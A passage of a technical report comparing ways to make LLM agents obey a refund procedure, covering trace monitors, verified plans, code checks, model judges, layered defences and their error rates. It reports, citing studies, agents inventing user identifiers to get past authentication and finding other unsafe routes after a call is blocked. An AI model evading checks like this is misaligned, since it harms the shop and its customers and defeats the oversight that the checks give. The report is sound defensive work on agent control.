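The comparisons are more informative than the 100% itself. An unrestricted Qwen3-32B broke the rules in most retail runs even though its prompt included the policy. AgentSpec's shortfall is harder to interpret because Kamath and colleagues translated the policy into AgentSpec's language themselves, which may explain part of the gap.

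### Why success rose but stayed below conformance

Part of the rise in task success comes from the definition of success. When an unrestricted agent reaches the right result but breaks a rule, the run counts as a failure. If Agent-C makes the same agent take the missing step, the run counts as a success, although the result is unchanged. On retail tasks, unrestricted Sonnet 4.5 broke a rule in 7.0% of runs, and Agent-C raised its success by 3.9 points. This difference in counting could account for the whole gain if 57% of the rule-breaking runs had reached the right result. For Qwen3-32B, the share would need to be 45%. These shares are plausible, since most of the correct results in CXBench also involved a violation.

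Enforcement can also improve results. A rejected call cannot damage the database, and the agent can try again, as in the tea-kettle exchange. The gains in FORGE's experiments are better evidence, because the scores there did not penalise violations. But a guard can lower success by rejecting too many calls. In the tea-kettle case, DynaGuard let the agent read the order without identifying the customer and then rejected many other calls.

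The success rate stayed below the conformance rate because the rules forbid certain calls but don't specify which calls the customer needs. An agent can identify the customer, get confirmation and still exchange a kettle for the wrong model. Of the retail runs that conformed, 82% succeeded with unrestricted Sonnet 4.5 and 80% with Agent-C, so conforming runs were no more likely to succeed under enforcement. On airline tasks, gaps in the benchmark's policy and reference answers may also have lowered scores.

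### What backtracking adds

To test the token-level part separately, Kamath and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B both with backtracking and with the coarser method for hosted models. The token counts are averages each time the agent ran:

| Domain and method | Task success | Input tokens | Output tokens | Discarded tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail, backtracking | 42.1% | 4,156 | 359 | 18 |
| Retail, whole reply again | 36.5% | 5,437 | 600 | 257 |
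| Airline, backtracking | 39.3% | 3,885 | 415 | 23 |
| Airline, whole reply again | 36.7% | 6,522 | 899 | 498 |

Both methods achieved 100% conformance, so the guarantee comes from checking each call before it runs, and users of hosted models can have it too. Backtracking mainly reduces waste, because it erases the rejected call but keeps any reasoning before it, while the coarser method discards the reasoning too. The kept reasoning may support the rejected call, but task success was still higher with backtracking.

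Agent-C slowed the agents. Qwen3-32B took an average of 480 seconds per ordinary task with Agent-C, compared with 333 seconds unrestricted, 409 with AgentSpec and 494 with DynaGuard. On retail tasks, Qwen3-8B's average time more than doubled, from 149 to 331 seconds. The figures do not separate the solver's time from the time spent on retries or longer sessions. ContrAgent's checks, which do not query a solver, typically took under a millisecond. Xiao and colleagues describe Agent-C as relying on token-level control, but only the version for open models does.

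Automata with access to the shop's records would be enough for the five refund rules. A solver becomes more useful when rules compare many arguments or might conflict. Ordinary code can also check the rules. In tests on τ²-bench, Bhat and colleagues had a model write one Python function per rule. Each function takes the proposed call and the history and returns a verdict with a reason.

### Proving the policy code, or predicting a violation

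*VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues at Google, 2025) has a language model write the policy as a program, together with conditions the program must meet. Automated tests catch ordinary mistakes. A verifier then tries to prove that if the preconditions hold when the program starts, the postconditions hold when it ends. If the proof fails, the model uses the verifier's error report to revise the program.

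For the refund procedure, the verifier might prove that a function always refuses payment when its argument `identity_verified` is false. But VeriGuard uses a language model to fill in the arguments during the run. If the agent's output falsely states that the customer was verified, and the model sets the argument to true on that basis, the function will approve the refund. The shop should therefore set this argument from the trace.

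When a call breaks the policy, VeriGuard can end the task, block the action, withhold the tool's result or prompt the agent for a new plan. Miculicich and colleagues tested it against attacks and on access control, such as which patient databases a staff member may query. These tests were not designed to measure whether an agent follows the steps of a long procedure in order.

ProbGuard, a 2025 system by Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, gives no such proof. According to Xiao and colleagues, it uses a learned model of the agent to estimate future risk and intervenes when the estimate passes a threshold. This might help with R5, where a reminder is most useful before the session closes. But a low threshold would interrupt many runs that were going well, and a high one would miss violations, so a rule such as R1 still needs an exact check.

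### Verified plans and repeated blocks

In *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026), a later system, the agent writes a plan before its first tool call, with branches for different tool results, and a verifier checks every path through the plan. In one example, the plan cancels a flight booking made within the last 24 hours but omits the required check that no flight in the booking has already been flown, so the verifier rejects the plan and the agent repairs it. For the refund procedure, the verifier could similarly reject a plan that omits the notice after the refund, which Agent-C would detect only at the end.

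The agent can still depart from its plan, so a monitor also checks each call during the run. If the monitor blocks a call, the agent gets a simplified flowchart of the remaining steps. When the planner cannot produce a fully verified plan within its retry limit, Soteria uses the best partly verified one and warns the agent about the rules that the plan has not been proven to follow.

Across 207 tasks and four models, He and colleagues report 100% conformance and task success 4.7 to 43.9 points above the best baseline for each model and benchmark. They too count a run as successful only if it follows the rules, so part of the gain in task success may come from that definition. They did not compare their system with Agent-C, and Xiao and colleagues did not compare ContrAgent with it either, so it is unclear which approach works best on the same tasks.

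Enforcement does not always improve compliance. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) tested seven models on artificial procedures whose tools only did arithmetic, and scored compliance as the weighted share of rules a run satisfied. Without enforcement, every model did worst on the overall order of calls. In one setting, the software blocked a violating call with a warning but let it through if the agent repeated it unchanged. Compliance rose for five models, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which went from 0.60 to 0.87. It fell from 0.87 to 0.83 for Qwen3-Next-80B and from 0.91 to 0.90 for Qwen3.5-397B.

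A stricter setting ended the run after repeated violations of the same rule. Three of the seven models got their lowest scores under this setting because they had no chance to recover. Elkoussy and Perez warn that stopping partway through a transaction can itself do harm, for example if the refund agent is halted before it sends the notice.

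## Choosing and combining methods for a given procedure

No single method enforces all five refund rules, so a shop has to choose a method for each rule and then a backup in case that method fails.

### How the methods compare

In the ratings below, M means an experiment measured the effect, directly or through a close substitute. A means the rating rests on argument. "Untested" means there is neither good evidence nor a strong argument.

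| Method | Where it acts | Mid-generation? | Access needed | Skipped step | Wrong order | Wrong content | Drift | Rationalisation | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules in the prompt | Before generation | No | Text | Some, A | Some, M | Some, M | Some, M | Untested | None |
| Token mask | At each token | Yes | Token probabilities, or a schema the provider supports | Within a written plan, A | Within a written plan, A | Some, M | None, A | None, A | The text fits the pattern |
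| Activation steering | Inside the network | Yes | Weights and activations | Untested | Weak, A | Some, M | Untested | Untested | None for the text |
| Edited reasoning | On text already written | Yes | Reasoning or thoughts that the developer can edit | Some, A | Some, A | Some, M | Some, A | Weak, A | The edited words only |
| Code check on tool calls | Before a tool runs | No | Text | Strong for prerequisites, M | Strong, M | Strong if records show it, M | Strong for tool calls, A | None, A | A refused call does not run |
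| Model judge | Before a call or reply | No | Text | Some, M | Some, M | Some, M | Untested | Untested | None |
| Agent-C (trace check with token-level retries) | When a call is complete | Yes, on open models | Token probabilities, or text for the coarser version | Strong for prerequisites, M | Strong, M | Strong if records show it, M | Strong for tool calls, A | None, A | A refused call does not run |
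| Fixed workflow | Between steps | No | Text | Strong, A | Strong, A | Some, A | Strong, A | None, A | Code runs the steps in order |

Only methods that leave the decision to ordinary code have strong ratings. How well these methods work depends on whether the rules are correct, the records are accurate and there is no other way to take the action. No method does well on rationalisation, but this matters less when code makes the decision. If the customer has accepted the terms and the trace shows it, the refund complies with R2 whatever the model's real reason for paying. Rationalisation remains a problem for decisions that the shop leaves to the model, such as whether a photograph shows a faulty kettle.

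### Published comparisons

Lavrenko and Molodnitskaia rate ten classes of method against their own list of failure types. Only two classes get a "strong" rating for any failure type. Rule-based expert systems are rated strong for local errors and omitted steps, and the researchers' own system is rated strong for drift and local errors. These ratings are the researchers' judgements. Their experiment scored only whether the final answer recommended steroids, so it could not measure how well a method handles each type of failure.

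Their coverage table also has no row for activation steering or workflow guardrails. Guardrails would be comparable to their system at preventing drift, because a check on tool calls is as strict at the fortieth message as at the first. Their separate table of control points does include guardrails, and lists their benefits as "workflow safety" and a limited ability to repair text. That assessment is reasonable for text but understates the value of being able to stop an action.

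The control-theory survey by Nosrati and colleagues compares prompting, activation steering, LiSeCo and model editing. It usefully notes that model editing changes the weights permanently, while the other three methods have only temporary effects. However, it describes ordinary steering as state feedback, meaning a correction that depends on the system's current state. LiSeCo works this way, but ordinary steering adds the same vector at every token. The survey also says that LiSeCo has provable guarantees, but these cover a probe's scores and not the text. It concludes that enforceable hard constraints remain largely unrealised. This is fair for most of what a model writes, but too pessimistic for what an agent does, because code can block a tool call.

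*Inference-Time Control for Trustworthy Large Language Models* groups methods into controls around the model, changes inside it and systems of several models. It assesses them for safety, privacy, fairness and factuality, none of which covers a rule about the order of steps, such as R1. It also calls guardrails "soft controls", a term that suits a classifier that estimates whether a message is harmful, but not code that searches the trace for a successful identity check.

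*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) offers the comparison closest to the shop's problem because it considers what each method guarantees about actions. It finds that monitors such as AgentSpec and Agent-C best combine practicality with demonstrated improvements, but guarantee only the next step or a short horizon. Verification before deployment gives firmer guarantees, but only for finite workflows that developers specify in advance. "Short horizon" understates what Agent-C does, since its solver looks for any valid way to finish the run. Still, the firmer guarantees of advance verification favour a fixed workflow for a procedure as short as a refund.

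### Showing, telling or enforcing

Several of these methods use a record of which steps have happened. Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, tested how strongly that record should act on the agent. They gave agents procurement projects in which a simulated user requested steps out of order, cancelled some and had others redone. The agent had to carry out each permitted step exactly once. The results are for Qwen3-235B without step-by-step reasoning:

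| How the record reached the agent | Projects completed without error |
|---|---|
| Only through the conversation | 38% |
| As an accurate checklist, every turn | 55% |
| As an instruction for the current request | 84% |
| As an instruction, with software refusing violations | 98% |

In one project, the user mentioned an insurance certificate that the agent had already obtained. The agent replied that the checklist marked the step as done, then booked it again. In the refund procedure, showing an agent the refund history might likewise fail to prevent a second refund.

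The 98% reflects the quality of the record more than the quality of the agent, since a trivial program that approved every request would score 99% behind the same gate, according to Zhang and colleagues. The gaps between the four arrangements narrowed when the model reasoned before each turn.

Enforcement also helped on τ²-bench's airline tasks, raising the same model's success rate from 39% to 54%. It made no difference to a smaller model that rarely broke the policy. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) likewise found that code checks on actions can raise task success.

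PM-Bench, where the agent has to recognise from free text when a task is due, gave the opposite result. Showing the record worked at least as well as enforcement, and enforcing a model's mistaken judgements made the smaller agent perform worse than it did with the conversation alone. A shop should therefore enforce what it can determine from its records, and be much more careful about enforcing a model's interpretation.

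### Choosing a method for each rule

The choice can follow five steps:

1. Find out whether software can see a violation in the trace or the shop's records. If it can't, try to change the procedure so that it can, as the button for accepting the terms does for R2. Use a model judge only for what still depends on meaning.
2. Decide whether the rule concerns order, content or a later obligation. Refusing a call can enforce the first two. An obligation needs software that carries out the missing step.
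3. Ask whether the shop can undo the action. If not, the check has to come first. If it can do so cheaply, a later check may be enough and avoids blocking good actions.
4. Give the rule the strongest method that fits these answers.
5. Work out what that method will miss, and add a second one that covers the gap.

A proof in *What Can Be Enforced?* (Shawn Ray, 2026) supports the second step. It extends Schneider's limit on monitors to agents that use tools. Even a gate that can replace an action as well as block it cannot enforce the rule that a confirmation eventually follows every payment, which has the same form as R5.

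The third step affects how cautious a fallible judge should be. Suppose the judge estimates that a refund breaks R2 with probability p. Blocking the refund is worthwhile if p times the cost of a bad refund exceeds (1 − p) times the cost of a wrong block. If a bad refund costs $50 and a wrong block costs $2 in staff time, the shop should block whenever p is above 2/52, or about 4%. If the shop could reverse a bad refund for $1, the threshold would rise to about 67%.

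For the fifth step, the second method should have information that the first one lacks. Shawn Ray also proves that no combination of judges using the same information can beat the best possible rule based on that information. Two weak judges together may still do better than one, but adding more models that read the same ambiguous reply can't get past that limit. A record of the customer's click can, because it adds information that the reply doesn't contain.

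For the refund procedure, the steps lead to these choices:

| Rule | Can software see a violation? | Type | Can the shop undo it? | First method | Second method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | Yes, in the trace | Order | No, the agent has already read the order | Refuse every call that reveals an order before a successful check | Keep the database key on the server until the check succeeds, in case a call bypasses the monitor |
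| R2 | Only if the website records acceptance | Order and meaning | Seldom | Refuse the refund until the customer has accepted the terms for that order | Have a model judge look for signs that the agent misdescribed the terms |
| R3 | Yes, with payment records | Content | Seldom | Have the payment service look up the original method | Pass expired cards to a person |
| R4 | Yes, with the refund history | Content | Seldom | Have the payment service refuse a second refund | Compare payments with orders every day |
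| R5 | Yes, when the session closes | Obligation | Mostly, by sending it late | Send any missing notice before closing | Store unsent notices outside the session and retry |

The prompt should still state all five rules, because this takes little effort and reduces the number of refused calls. The shop also needs a fallback for cases that none of the methods can settle. Ramnauth and colleagues describe how robots hand control to a simpler, well-understood controller when a monitor can no longer confirm that conditions are safe. A refund agent could hand the case to the fixed workflow or to a member of staff.

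### What two layers leave behind

Suppose the shop has 1,000 sessions, each with one action that matters. With the rules only in the prompt, 8% of the sessions contain a violation. The shop then adds a code check. The check cannot detect a quarter of the violations, such as those that depend on what a customer meant. It catches 95% of the rest and wrongly blocks 1% of good actions.

Of the 80 violations, 60 are visible, and the check stops 57 of them. That leaves 3 visible and 20 invisible violations, so the violation rate falls from 8% to 2.3%. The check also blocks about 9 of the 920 good sessions. Catching every visible violation would prevent only 3 more.

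The 8% is realistic for some agents. Kamath and colleagues found that GPT-5, with the policy in its prompt, broke a rule in 8.1% of retail runs and 28.7% of airline runs. The assumption about visibility may be too optimistic, because Yu and colleagues found that code caught only 137 of the 466 false passes (29%) in CXBench. At that rate, 58 of the 80 violations would remain instead of 23. However, CXBench counts minor omissions, and its software had already taken over the submission step, so the share that code catches in a shop's own runs could be higher.

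Now add a model judge that catches 80% of all violations and wrongly stops 5% of good sessions. The result depends on whether the judge misses the same violations as the code:

| Arrangement | Violations left | Good sessions stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 80 | 0 |
| Prompt and code check | 23 | 9 |
| With a judge whose misses are independent of the code's | 5 | 55 |
| With a judge whose misses overlap with the code's as much as possible | 16 | 55 |

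The judge misses 16 of the 80 violations. If its misses are independent of the code's, it still catches 80% of the 23 violations that got past the code. In the worst case, all 16 misses are among those 23, and it catches only 7. Its average accuracy is the same in both cases, so the shop has to test it on violations that the code misses to tell them apart.

The layers' errors are likely to overlap, because a reply such as "fine, whatever" is hard for any reader to interpret. Adding another model may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a different kind of judge, and using the two in sequence helped little. The layers can also share a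 human error. If whoever writes the prompt, the code and the judge's instructions forgets that a surname search reveals orders, none of the layers will prevent that breach of R1.

It may be better to make more violations visible to the code check. If the button for accepting terms exposed half of the invisible violations, about 14 violations would remain even without a judge, and the check would still block only about 9 good sessions. That is better than the judge's worst case and turns away far fewer customers.

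These calculations assume that a blocked agent stays blocked. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* describes models that invented user identifiers to get past authentication, or found another unsafe route after a block. If the agent found another route in a tenth of the 57 blocked sessions, the code check would leave about 29 violations instead of 23. Deliberate fraud could raise the number further, because a fraudster can reuse any wording that works.

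### How methods affect one another

Combining methods that only influence the model often works, as with written workflows and memory vectors. Other combinations remain untested. For example, Lavrenko and Molodnitskaia suggest using steering to discourage a model from jumping to a diagnosis, then editing only the errors that remain, which they expect would reduce repeated repairs.

Some methods work against each other. An instruction to keep going until the job is finished can encourage an agent to look for a way around a block. A forced tool call removes the agent's chance to reason before acting. *Inference-Time Control for Trustworthy Large Language Models* warns that several filters together can turn away too many customers even if each looks acceptable alone. In the example, the code stops 1% of good sessions and the judge stops 5%, so together they stop almost 6%. Repeated checks also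 add up. If an agent makes five checked calls per session and 1% of calls are wrongly blocked, 4.9% of good sessions are affected.

The best combinations use methods that cover different gaps. Soteria, by He and colleagues, uses a verifier to look ahead through the agent's plan and a monitor to catch departures from it. The monitor also compares each tool's result with what the tool was supposed to do. If the two don't match, the run stops, because the proof about the plan relied on the tool's description.

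Recorded sessions can't show how an agent responds to a block, so the shop has to test the whole combination in a sandbox.

### Delay

The code checks in ContrAgent and FORGE typically took less than a millisecond. *ProbGuard* (2025) reports that predicting violations took less than 50 milliseconds for household agents and about 100 for driving. In one of the ContrAgent comparisons, a language model that selected the allowed tools took about half a second per call. Over ten tool calls, the code checks would add less than 0.01 seconds, ProbGuard's predictions up to about 1 second, and the language model about 5 seconds.

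Checks that don't depend on each other can run at the same time, so the customer waits only for the slowest. This doesn't reduce the computing resources they need. In tests by Kamath and colleagues, DynaGuard's extra model raised peak graphics memory from 68 to 81 gigabytes. Retries can take longer than the checks but affect only some sessions, so the shop should look at its slowest sessions as well as the average.

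### Upkeep and retesting

A rule may exist in several places, such as the prompt, the code and the judge's instructions. If the shop starts allowing refunds to gift cards but updates only the prompt, the agent will offer a refund that the payment service rejects. Such mismatches are easier to find if a single list gives each rule an identifier and links to every place that implements it. Lavrenko and Molodnitskaia propose rerunning old tests whenever a protocol changes, and measuring how much expert time it takes to maintain the rules.

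A new model affects each method differently:

| Method | What to redo after changing the agent's model |
|---|---|
| Prompt | Retest every rule, including in long sessions |
| Token mask | Rebuild the masks if the new model has a different vocabulary |
| Steering | Extract new vectors and search again for the layer and strength |
| Edited reasoning | Check that the triggers still match the way the model writes |
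| Code check | Keep the rules, but retest how the agent responds to a block |
| Model judge | Compare its verdicts with human ones on the new model's sessions |

Access can change too, since the new model may not offer token probabilities or editable reasoning.

Small tests can miss a decline. With a violation rate near 8%, two samples of 1,000 independent sessions can easily differ by 2.4 percentage points by chance. The shop could detect a rise to 12%, but probably not a rise to 9%. It should also count refused calls separately from completed violations, because a gate can hide a decline in the agent's behavior. If refused refunds double after an upgrade while violations stay the same, the agent is relying more on the check, and any mistake in that check will do more damage.
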